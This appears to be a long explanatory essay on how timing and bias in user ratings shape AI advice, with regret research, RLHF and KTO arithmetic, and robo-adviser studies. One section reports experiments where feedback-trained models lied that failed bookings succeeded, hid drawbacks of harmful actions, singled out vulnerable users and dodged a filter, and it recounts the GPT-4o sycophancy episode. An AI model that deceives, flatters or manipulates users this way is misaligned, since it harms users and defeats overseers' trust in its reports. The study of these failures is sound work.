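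The error comes from how the scores are spaced. A gain of 100 earns only half a star more than a gain of 20, so the average mostly reflects how often advice succeeds and only slightly reflects how much it achieves. Suppose raters instead scored results on a straight line from 1.5 for −50 to 4.5 for +100. The safe advice would then get 2.9 when it succeeded and 2.3 when it failed, for an average of 2.84, and the bold advice would keep its 3.6. These raters would still be judging purely by results, but their average would rank the advice correctly. With the scores in the table, the bold advice would have to succeed about 77% of the time, instead of 70%, to match the safe advice's average.

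Ordinary loss aversion doesn't explain the reversal. If the units are money and losses count double, the bold advice is worth 70 − 30 = 40 and the safe advice 18 − 2 = 16. Losses would have to count more than about 3.7 times as much as gains for the safe advice to be worth more. Someone who would be ruined by a loss of 50 has good reason to avoid the bold advice, but then the table should list that loss as much worse than −50.

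The ratings in this example are invented, but Baron and Hershey found a similar pattern in real ratings of decisions about money gambles. Forty students read about a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and would learn the result of the gamble either way. They rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30.

| His choice | Result of the gamble | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Wins $300 | 7.5 |
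| Gamble | Wins nothing | −6.5 |
| Sure $200 | Would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| Sure $200 | Would have won nothing | 15.1 |

Weighting these scores by the chance of each result gives 4.7 for the gamble and about 10.5 for the sure $200, although the gamble pays $240 on average. The students may have preferred the sure money before they knew any result, so outcome bias may not explain the whole gap. The last two rows isolate the effect of knowing what the man missed, because he received $200 in both. His decision scored lower when he had missed a larger prize. A client who sold a fund and can still look up its price may mark down the advice for the same reason, as regret theory would suggest.

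### Regret over acting and over holding back

A user's rating of advice can change over time even without further results. Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, proposed that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long run. They asked people what others in a scenario would regret soon afterwards and much later, and also asked them about their own regrets from two periods.

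Gilovich and Medvec explained the pattern by arguing that the pain of a mistaken action is sharp but fades sooner than the pain of a missed chance. Daniel Kahneman disagreed, because he thought old regrets about not acting were mostly wistful and not very troubling. The three settled much of their disagreement in *Varieties of regret*, a joint paper which found that regrets over actions mainly bring "hot" emotions such as anger. Whether a missed chance leaves lasting pain or only wistfulness matters for ratings. A user still in pain over a chance she passed up may blame the assistant that advised her not to act, while a user who is merely wistful may have no complaint.

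The Blog Herald's *Studies on regret suggest people are surprisingly good at making peace* describes another explanation that Gilovich has since offered. Regrets about failing a duty tend to be concrete, and people can often do something about them. Regrets about never becoming the person one hoped to be are vaguer and harder to resolve, and they usually concern things left undone. If this explanation is right, the long-run pattern should be stronger for advice about a vocation than for advice about a savings account.

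The evidence for the pattern has weakened. Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the original studies in 2022. According to FORRT's entry on the 1994 paper, they found support in three, with smaller effects, and none in the fourth. Silicon Canals, an online magazine, reports that the replication had 988 American participants, and that a much-quoted split of 84 to 16 in the original came from 32 people. In the fourth study, people reported their own recent and lifetime regrets, and the balance between regretted actions and inactions barely differed between the two. That study is the closest of the four to a delayed survey, but it compared recent regrets with older ones, so it couldn't show how regret over a single decision changes over time.

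If the pattern holds, the date of a survey affects which advice gets higher ratings. Suppose that advice to act and advice to wait are equally good, and each turns out badly half the time. Users give 4 stars when things go well. After a week, they take off 2 stars for an action that went badly and 1 star for a missed chance. After ten years, they take off 1 star for the action and 2 for the missed chance. Advice to act then averages 3 stars after a week and 3.5 after ten years, while advice to wait averages 3.5 and then 3. Training on the one-week survey would therefore make the assistant more cautious, and training on the ten-year survey would make it more daring.

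Taken together with outcome bias and hindsight bias, this suggests what each survey would favour.

| Survey sent after | What most shapes the score | Advice that should score higher |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Few results, and fresh regret over actions | Leave things alone, or take a step that is easy to undo |
| One year | Early results, which are partly luck but seem to have been foreseeable | Choices that usually end in a small, visible gain |
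| Ten years | Long-run results, faded memories and regret over missed chances | Take the chance |

These rows are inferences, and the last is the least secure because it depends on the part of the pattern that failed to replicate. The first row could also be wrong for someone who has just lost money. After a crash, doing nothing may feel like the more unusual choice, and so the one she is more likely to regret. The ten-year survey has the advantage of covering much more of the period over which true utility accrues than the other two do.

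### Who gets the blame

A user who expects to share the blame may welcome a firm recommendation, but may assign the blame differently once they know the result. Neuroscience News' *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame* describes five studies in which Kaitlin Woolley and Sunita Sah examined this with 3,200 people. Participants chose between two lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. For some, an adviser who knew no more than they did first recommended the worse lottery. In four of the studies, participants then received the lowest possible prize, 10 cents.

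People who had followed advice against their own better judgement felt more responsible for the result than people who had chosen alone, but they didn't blame the adviser more. Woolley and Sah attribute this to people continuing to think about the better choice they had been about to make, which made the result seem within their control. People who only compared the options in advance expected to feel less to blame if they followed advice. People did not feel more responsible when they rejected poor advice or followed advice that matched their own view.

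Self-blame of this kind could keep users from giving bad advice low delayed ratings, because they direct their anger at themselves. It could also encourage sycophancy. An assistant trained to reduce the regret that users report could succeed in part by endorsing what they already want to do, which avoids the situation in which self-blame was strongest. Both points are extrapolations from lotteries in which the right choice was plain and the adviser had no expertise. But people often consult an assistant because they don't know what to do, and they may think it knows more than they do.

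People may also blame themselves less than they expect. Innovations Report's *Regrets, we've really had a few* describes research by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues on subway riders who had narrowly missed a train. Riders expected to blame themselves for a near miss, but those who had one blamed outside circumstances, such as badly posted maps. The results may differ from those of the lottery studies because the lottery participants had seen a better option and given it up, whereas a rider who misses a train usually hasn't.

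Stachowicz and Idzikowska compared AI and human advisers directly in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*. Their 212 participants imagined buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares, and every scenario ended badly. The adviser was an AI algorithm for some participants and a human expert for others. In half of the conditions, participants had followed advice that proved wrong, and in the other half they had rejected advice that proved right.

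Regret didn't differ overall between AI and human advice. Participants were somewhat more willing to take advice again from a human (3.00 on a five-point scale) than from the AI (2.71). But among those who had followed wrong advice, the scores were 2.04 for the human and 1.86 for the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore gives no good evidence that users punish an AI's mistake more than a person's. Its regret measure was poor, because answers to its questions agreed only weakly with one another, and nobody had lost real money.

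The larger difference was between participants who followed advice and those who rejected it. Willingness to use the adviser again was 1.95 after following wrong advice and 3.75 after rejecting right advice, although average regret was about 4 out of 5 in both groups. As Stachowicz and Idzikowska point out, the groups also differed in whether the advice was correct, so the study can't separate the effect of following advice from the effect of its being wrong. Participants may simply have been learning which advisers to trust.

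Reported regret is therefore a poor substitute for a rating of the advice. A company that trained an assistant to minimise it would penalise good advice whenever users ignored the advice and regretted the result. To interpret a delayed survey, the company would need to know whether each user followed the advice and what they were inclined to do before asking for it. Users' inclinations are best recorded at the start of the conversation, because hindsight may change their answers once they know the result.

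## What happens when a model is trained on immediate ratings

Immediate ratings arrive in large numbers at almost no cost, and hindsight can't distort them, so a company has good reason to train on them instead of waiting for a later survey. But they reflect the fear or relief users feel at the time. Even a slight preference for one answer in the ratings can cause a large change in the advice, because training for approval keeps moving the model towards the more popular answer until something limits the shift, rather than making it give each answer in proportion to its popularity.

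### How training widens a small gap

In RLHF, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model usually does the holding back. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the standard form of the goal. Training looks for the model with the highest

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the price of each unit of drift. The model that does best on this goal gives each reply with

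new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. With only two possible replies, Z cancels out:

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose that in the week after a market fall, 80% of clients give a thumbs-up to "sell now" and 55% give one to "hold". The company uses these approval rates as rewards, so "sell now" earns 0.25 more. Before training, the assistant answers "sell now" 20% of the time, or odds of one to four. At β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(2.5), or about 12, which raises them to about three to one, a probability of 75%. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, and the probability is 97%.

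| Training | Clients told to sell | Average approval | Average cost per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | $800 |
| β = 0.1 | 75% | 74% | $3,000 |
| β = 0.05 | 97% | 79% | $3,900 |

The last column assumes that everyone follows the advice and uses the earlier example, in which selling a $160,000 fund costs a client $4,000 on average compared with holding it. The training raises approval, the company's own measure of success, by 19 points, but leaves the average client about $3,100 worse off.

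The result depends only on the difference between the two replies' approval rates. General politeness that raised both rates by ten points would not change the result. But a bias that favours one reply does harm even when it is small. With a gap of 5 points, the share of clients told to sell would still double at β = 0.05, from 20% to 40%.

Training can also promote replies that the starting model rarely gives. Suppose that 1% of its replies tell the client to sell and praise her for trusting her instincts, and that 95% of clients approve of such replies. After training at β = 0.05, the flattering reply and the plain advice to sell each make up about 49% of replies, and advice to hold falls from 79% to just over 1%.

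These figures describe the end point that the formula predicts, but real training may stop earlier and usually combines several rewards. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward, so a company that scored approval from 0 to 100 would need a β a hundred times as large for the same result. Some of the 25-point gap may be deserved, if many of the clients will need their money within months, but training amplifies that part along with the part that comes from fear.

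### Prospect theory inside the training loss

Many training methods need a choice between two replies, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to learn from these single ratings without a separate reward model. The method is named after Kahneman and Tversky because the quantity it maximises, like the value function in their prospect theory, has a reference point and flattens out on both sides of it.

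For each rated reply, KTO computes

r = log(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the starting model)

If training has doubled the reply's probability, r is 0.69. If training has halved it, r is −0.69. KTO then compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall, and assigns a value:

liked reply: λ_D · σ(β(r − z))

disliked reply: λ_U · σ(β(z − r))

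The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and β again limits how far the model drifts. Training raises the total value by making liked replies more likely and disliked replies less likely. The gains and losses in KTO are therefore changes in the model's probabilities, and the client's $160,000 isn't part of the calculation.

Two weights replace prospect theory's λ: λ_D sets how much liked replies count, and λ_U sets how much disliked replies count. Both are 1 by default, but developers can adjust them to balance uneven data. With one liked reply for every ten disliked ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. In total, liked replies then count 1 to 1.5 times as much as disliked ones, whereas loss aversion would give disliked replies more weight. For tasks where avoiding bad output matters more, such as preventing toxic language,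 they suggest giving disliked replies more total weight.

These settings come from trial and error on benchmarks, not from measurements of people. In one series of tests, a model trained with λ_D at 1 scored 52.6 on a set of hard reasoning problems, compared with 30.5 at 0.5 and 45.3 at 2.

Neither weight reduces the client's own loss aversion, which had its effect earlier, when she chose between a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. At the start of training, when r and z are both zero, the net push towards a reply is proportional to

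λ_D × share of thumbs-up − λ_U × share of thumbs-down

With both weights at 1, the push is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for "sell now" and 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 for "hold". If a developer makes the training more loss-averse by raising λ_U to 2, the pushes become 0.4 and −0.35, so the training now discourages advice to hold. The difference between the two is always 0.25 × (λ_D + λ_U), so training favors "sell now" for any positive weights. To correct for frightened raters, the developer would have to know how much of the gap in ratings came from fear, and the ratings don't contain that information.

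The flat ends of the curve also mean that when a model already strongly favours a reply, an extra thumbs-down on it changes almost nothing. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this mainly as protection against mislabelled data, but they accept that the method may also ignore important examples that are hard to learn. If only a few clients recognise that a popular piece of advice is bad, their ratings could look the same as mislabelled data.

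KTO matched or beat the leading pairwise method on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and in one comparison scored 13.5 points higher on school mathematics problems. These tests show that developers can train a capable model on single labels, but none of them tracked people who acted on the model's advice. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts the same loss to train reasoning models for factual accuracy. Developers can often check a factual answer straight away, unlike advice on a retirement decision.

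### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO to train a model repeatedly on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model scored its replies from 1 to 10 as the user might. The researchers treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and used the updated model in the next round.

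The conversations covered therapy-style talk, politics, bookings and advice on risky actions. The starting model behaved well in nearly all of them, but within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour, which grew more extreme as training went on. This behaviour first came only from random variation in the model's replies, much as the 1% reply took over in the market example. When a booking tool failed, for instance, the model learned to tell users the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and rated honest reports of it poorly.

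In the action-advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something they hadn't done before, such as smoking, neglecting medication or playing online bingo to relax. After the chatbot replied, a second model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action.

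Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, since harmful actions don't reliably please people. But it does illustrate a problem with short delays. The later ratings came after the user had acted, yet they reflected only the pleasant part of the outcome. A survey sent the day after a first cigarette would have the same problem. Liang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by simulating later consequences before anyone gives a rating.

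In the therapy-style conversations, most simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but an exploitable minority rewarded encouragement of harmful habits such as gambling or drug use. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged the harmful habits only with them. This information initially hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints and left other cues.

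The amplification formula explains why a small minority is enough. It applies to each prompt separately, so if a prompt shows what kind of user is asking, the odds can shift for that user alone. Average approval barely changes. Suppose exploitable users approve of a harmful reply 95% of the time and a sensible one 40% of the time. If they are 2% of users, giving all of them the harmful reply raises overall approval by 0.02 × 55, or about one percentage point. The model trained with 2% exploitable users also scored no differently from the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

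One of the two remedies the researchers tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This reduced the harmful behaviour very little but improved the model's benchmark scores, so a company relying on those scores might have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

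Real people may not behave like these simulated users. Williams and colleagues argue that a small share of people who rate this way would be enough to produce the same behavior. This is plausible, but it leaves open how large the share is and how easily a model could identify these people in a real conversation. The experiments date from 2024 and used models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they show what training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce, but not how often today's assistants behave this way.

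### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it later withdrew. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update reached all users on 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI only partly blames the new thumbs-based reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

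A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores "hold" 0.1 above "sell now", while thumbs score "sell now" 0.25 above "hold". If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, "hold" is ahead by 0.03, and at β = 0.05 the share of clients told to sell falls from 20% to 12%. If thumbs make up 40%, "sell now" is ahead by 0.04, and the share rises from 20% to 36%, even though the main signal still has the larger weight.

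The tests before release mostly favoured the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on these measures, so the tests were poorly suited to revealing a fault in training on thumbs ratings.

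The episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with and without the thumbs reward. It says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy is more likely when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, and calls the choice of rater understudied. Williams and colleagues offer a reason to agree: a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. A stranger rating the client's answer wouldn't share her fear, but also wouldn't know how badly she needs the money.

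In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the August 2025 post that promised better measures of long-term usefulness, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback. Neither statement explains what period counts as long-term, how the company measures satisfaction over that period or how much weight it gives that satisfaction in training. Long-term satisfaction would also be a delayed rating, so knowing the outcome would distort it.

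OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same month, describes a more specific remedy, in which the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were less common from the main model than from GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

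This is a large improvement in what the score measures, but the score may miss some replies that please now and do harm later. The client who asked whether to sell hadn't stated an opinion, so an assistant that told her to sell was offering relief rather than agreement or flattery. A grader looking for sycophancy could pass that answer.

OpenAI decided that ChatGPT shouldn't give a verdict on some personal questions. If a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, it should help them weigh the decision. If users prefer firm recommendations because they expect to share the blame with it, training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will work against this policy, and OpenAI will need other rewards to maintain it.

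### Half a million rated conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how real users rated conversations in which an assistant might have led them astray. The study, led from Anthropic, sampled more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model rated three kinds of "disempowerment potential" in each interaction as absent, mild, moderate or severe. The three kinds were whether the interaction could give the user false beliefs, whether the user handed over moral judgements, and whether they handed over important decisions or actions.

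Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. The pattern held across subject areas, so it isn't merely because people are happier discussing relationships than software. The researchers then separated the conversations that showed signs that the potential had become real.

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up |
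|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below average |
| The user had made a moral judgement against their own values | Well below average |

The low approval in the last two rows often came with regret. In a separate sample of conversations, some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote for them, then returned to say it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These are close to delayed ratings, because the users had acted and seen a result. But the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. People who have just voiced regret will give fewer thumbs-up, so part of the difference comes from how Sharma and colleagues defined the category.

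The high approval of false beliefs is more troubling for anyone who hopes that delaying the ratings will fix them. Most of these users still held the belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting people. Waiting helps only if something corrects the user. If an assistant misstates the tax on the client's sale and she never finds out, her November rating will not reflect the error any more than her March rating did.

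Severe cases were rare. Of 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and health and wellness (about 5%), so advice is more exposed to the problem than coding help. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials from 2025 that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained interaction with AI, although participants in one readily followed the AI's personal advice.

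The approval figures don't show that users prefer being misled. People who hand over decisions may like Claude more, and might also have approved of a more careful reply, but they never saw one. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have been rating something else in it. The sample includes only Claude users who chose to give feedback. The classifier was within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, and the comparison depends on the boundary between mild and moderate.

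A further experiment tested whether a reward model would favour the same behaviour. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, and drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the reply that the reward model scored highest from increasingly large sets of candidates, which imitates stronger training. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common among the selected replies as the sets grew.

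The share of disempowering replies stayed roughly level. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, neither encouraged these replies nor reliably discouraged them. This is better than users' thumbs ratings alone would suggest, and is consistent with other training signals offsetting some of the users' bias. But a reward model that neither favours nor penalises disempowering replies can't counteract another signal, such as thumbs ratings, that favours them.

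The artificial prompts don't represent ordinary use, and the grader that identified disempowering replies was noisy. It sometimes graded the same advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A flat average could also hide opposite tendencies. For example, the reward model might raise the score of a reply for being firm about a job offer but lower it for being firm about a marriage.

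## Financial advice: evidence from robo-advisers

Robo-advisers are services that use algorithms to choose investments and often to manage them. The first ones launched after the 2008 financial crisis. Their records show what clients did when the market fell, which chatbot companies seldom see. A new client usually fills in an online questionnaire about her age, income, goals and attitude to risk. The service turns her answers into a risk score, picks a mix of low-cost funds to match it, and often trades for her when the mix drifts too far from its target.

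A large majority of robo-advisers choose the mix by mean-variance analysis, according to an industry survey that Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019) cite in *Personalized Robo-Advising*. The method looks for the portfolio with the highest

average return − (γ / 2) × variance of return

Variance measures how widely returns swing, and γ is the client's risk aversion. If she can choose only between a stock fund and a safe asset, the best share to put in stocks over a single period is

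(average stock return − safe return) / (γ × variance of stock return)

Suppose stocks return 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and the safe asset returns 1%. A client with a γ of 3.5 should put 0.07 / (3.5 × 0.04), or 50%, in stocks. Doubling her γ to 7 would halve that share to 25%.

Client ratings aren't part of this calculation, so a client's portfolio stays the same however she rates the service, unless she also changes her answers about risk. Firms say they favour the method because it is easy to compute and explain. Those that focus on long-term investing also try to stop clients from reacting to the market, so they have little reason to let those reactions influence the portfolio. The field evidence therefore shows how clients respond to automated advice and suggests what training on their responses would reward, but it doesn't show how that training would change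 the advice.

### Why a good portfolio often looks bad

In *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, Benartzi and Thaler (1993) tried to explain why stocks had earned so much more than safe bonds since 1926. Ordinary risk aversion could account for the gap only if investors were implausibly cautious. Someone that cautious would be just as happy with a guaranteed $51,209 to spend as with an even chance of having $50,000 or $100,000.

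Their explanation, *myopic loss aversion*, combines loss aversion with the habit of judging investments over short periods. They illustrate it with an example from the economist Paul Samuelson, whose colleague refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. If losses count 2.5 times as much as gains, one bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25. Two bets judged together are worth ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25, so the colleague should accept the pair if he doesn't have to watch the bets one at a time.

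The same arithmetic applies to a stock fund. With the average return of 8% and standard deviation of 20% that Benartzi and Thaler use in an example, and assuming that returns compound and that each period is independent of the last,

chance of a loss after T years = Φ(−0.327 × √T)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The figure 0.327 is the fund's typical yearly growth after allowing for compounding (about 6.0%) divided by the standard deviation of that growth (about 18.4%).

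| How often the client checks | Chance that the fund is down since the last check |
|---|---|
| Every trading day | 49% |
| Every month | 46% |
| Every year | 37% |
| Every ten years | 15% |

A client with $160,000 in this fund gains about $1,000 in an average month and $12,800 in an average year. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and judges each month separately, an average month is worth about −$1,900 to her. If she judges by the year instead, an average year is worth about +$6,000. A company that asked for a rating every month would collect nearly half its ratings from clients who had just lost money, even if the advice was excellent.

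Benartzi and Thaler estimated that investors would find stocks and bonds equally attractive, given their historical returns, if they judged their portfolios about once a year. How often people judge their portfolios is separate from how long they plan to invest, so someone saving for a retirement 30 years away can still feel each year's result as a gain or a loss. Benartzi and Thaler inferred the yearly figure from market returns and didn't observe how often anyone checked. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that the analysis fails when extreme returns are more common than standard models assume. The table has the same weakness, particularly in its ten-year row, where a single crash matters most.

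Experiments test the idea more directly. In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025) studied more than 2,000 online participants and found that narrow framing still affected risk-taking when the investments had realistic returns, contrary to recent claims that the effect appears only in artificial settings.

People who see their results often can usually act on them often too. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2025), by the same researchers, separated the two. Across two large studies, people took less risk mainly because they could revise their investments more often, not because they saw results more often. If this holds outside the laboratory, seeing an account balance every day harms investors less than having a chance to sell every day. A chatbot that will discuss selling at any hour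 offers that chance in every conversation. Neither study asked people to rate advice, so ratings could still rise and fall with the balance even if investment choices don't.

### How often an adviser should ask

Capponi and colleagues built a mathematical model of a robo-adviser that contacts its client at regular intervals to ask about her attitude to risk. Contact brings news, since she may have lost a job or learned more about investing. It also brings bias, because recent returns colour her answer:

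stated risk aversion = true risk aversion × exp(−β × average surprise)

The average surprise is the market's monthly return minus its expected return, averaged over the months since the last contact. The factor β measures how strongly the client reacts to this surprise. Because the function is exponential, a shortfall raises her stated risk aversion by more than an equally large surplus lowers it, which is how the model represents loss aversion.

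A hypothetical client has a true γ of 3.5, so the simple formula above puts 50% of her portfolio in stocks. Her β is 4, a value Capponi and colleagues use in an example. The market then falls 20% in a month when it was expected to rise slightly. If the service contacts her monthly, she now reports a γ of about 8, and the formula cuts her stocks to 22%. If it contacts her every three months and the other two months were normal, the average surprise is a third as large, so she reports about 4.6 and her stocks fall only to 38%.

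Waiting too long has its own cost, because the service misses real changes in her life. The paper gives an approximate formula for the average relative error in the service's estimate of her tolerance for risk. With the same β, yearly market swings of 20% and a 5% chance each month that her circumstances change her true attitude, the formula gives these errors:

| Time between contacts | Average error |
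|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% |
| 4 months | 12% |
| 12 months | 18% |

Constant contact would be best if clients had no bias, but the service should ask only once if clients' circumstances never changed. More volatile markets lengthen the best interval between contacts because they give clients more to react to.

These figures assume that the service decides when to contact the client. Capponi and colleagues expect more bias when market events trigger the contact, because contact then tends to follow extreme returns. Chatbot users start their own conversations, and the client with the $160,000 fund asked her question because the market had fallen. One robo-adviser, Wealthfront, lets clients change their risk score only once a month and encourages those who attempt more than three changes in a year to try another manager. A general chatbot has no such limit on how often someone can ask whether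 to sell.

The model assumes that true risk aversion can rise in a recession or after a personal setback, but that any further response to recent returns is bias. A client who has just lost $40,000 six years before retirement may have good reason to want less risk. A robo-adviser can't tell from her answer alone how much of the change is fear, and the paper doesn't estimate β from real clients.

Capponi and colleagues also asked whether a robo-adviser should do what clients want in a recession. They simulated ten years of investing with 60% in stocks during growth and three responses to a downturn.

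| Stocks in a recession | Average total return over ten years | Loss exceeded in the worst 1% of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to 42%, as clients tend to prefer | 74% | 11.7% |
| Keep at 60% | 88% | 11.8% |
| Raise to 78% | 104% | 13.4% |

Cutting stocks reduced returns by 14 percentage points and barely reduced the worst losses. This result assumes, based on historical averages, that stocks return more for each unit of risk during recessions. It also assumes that everyone can tell when a recession has begun. Capponi and colleagues recommend the middle course, partly because clients may lose patience with an algorithm that buys more while prices are falling. If users rate advice higher when it matches what they already want to do, training on immediate ratings would push an adviser towards the strategy in the first row.

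### Who quits when the market falls

Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services combines an algorithm that manages the portfolio with a human adviser who explains it and helps with matters such as tax and estate planning. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied about 55,000 of its clients between January 2014 and March 2018. On average, these clients were 64 years old and had $758,000 in the service.

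Vanguard assigned new clients to advisers based on which advisers were free and how many clients each already had. This made the assignment close to random, so clients of different advisers should have been similar at the start. Greig and colleagues divided the advisers into a high-retention and a low-retention half, based on the share of clients each one kept. When classifying a client's adviser, they left that client out of the calculation so that her own decision to stay or quit couldn't affect the label. The two groups of clients looked similar at the start, apart from small differences in age, sex and years with Vanguard.

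After three years, 90.6% of clients with high-retention advisers were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of other clients. The gap was larger after a month when the market fell.

| Adviser | Clients quitting in a month after the market rose | Clients quitting in a month after the market fell |
|---|---|---|
| Low retention | 0.369% | 0.505% |
| High retention | 0.283% | 0.296% |

High-retention advisers lowered the quit rate by about 23% in ordinary months and removed about 90% of the increase that followed a fall. The advisers had almost no influence on what clients owned, so better investments can't explain the difference.

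Greig and colleagues explain quitting with a model of learning. A client doesn't know how much better the service is than managing her own money. She starts with a belief and updates it after each result:

new belief = old belief + w × (result − old belief)

w = uncertainty / (uncertainty + noise)

Uncertainty is the variance of the client's belief about the service's quality, and noise is the variance of results around its true quality. She quits if her updated belief falls below the level that makes staying worthwhile. That level is higher if she dislikes dealing with an algorithm.

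Two hypothetical clients both expect the service to beat their alternative by 2 percentage points a year, and each will quit if her estimate drops below zero. Yearly results vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 12 points. The first client is fairly sure of her estimate, with a standard deviation of 3, so the weight w she gives to one year's result is 9 / (9 + 144), or about 6%. The second has a standard deviation of 6, so her w is 36 / (36 + 144), or 20%. The service then trails the alternative by 20 points in one year. Both clients reason correctly from what they believed, but the first lowers her estimate to 0.7 and stays, while the second lowers hers to −2.4 and leaves.

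In this model, a good human adviser keeps clients through a market fall mainly by making them more certain of what the service can do. Clients who had been enrolled longer didn't react measurably to bad markets, as the model predicts for people with little left to learn. But high-retention advisers still lowered these clients' quit rate by 21%. Greig and colleagues conclude that most of the advisers' effect in ordinary months comes from making the automated service less unpleasant to use, not from correcting pessimism about returns.

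The model doesn't show whether the advisers informed clients or merely persuaded them. Greig and colleagues say that salesmanship could change beliefs in the same way without conveying hard information. The sample also ends before the crash of 2020, so it provides little evidence about a fall as steep as the client's 20%.

If a company used retention as a training reward, an adviser that could only talk would learn whatever Vanguard's better advisers were doing, whether explanation or salesmanship. Greig and colleagues found similar results when they replaced market returns with each client's own returns. An adviser that also controlled the portfolio could therefore keep more clients by moving them into cash, where they would see no losses. Cash would cost the $160,000 client about $11,200 a year in expected return, at 8% for stocks and 1% for cash. This cost would lower the reward only if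 she noticed it and left.

The signal is also weak. With a low-retention adviser, a falling market raised monthly quitting by 0.136 percentage points. A company would need roughly 37,000 clients in each group for a month to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two versions of an adviser. Vanguard could run that test, but a small firm would mostly be training its adviser on random variation.

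### Who benefits, and who trades more

Staying with a service helps clients only if it improves on what they would otherwise do, as Vanguard's service probably did for many of its clients. In *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, Rossi and Utkus (2020) followed more than 80,000 people who had managed their own money before joining it.

| Average portfolio | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
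| In index funds | 47% | 83% |
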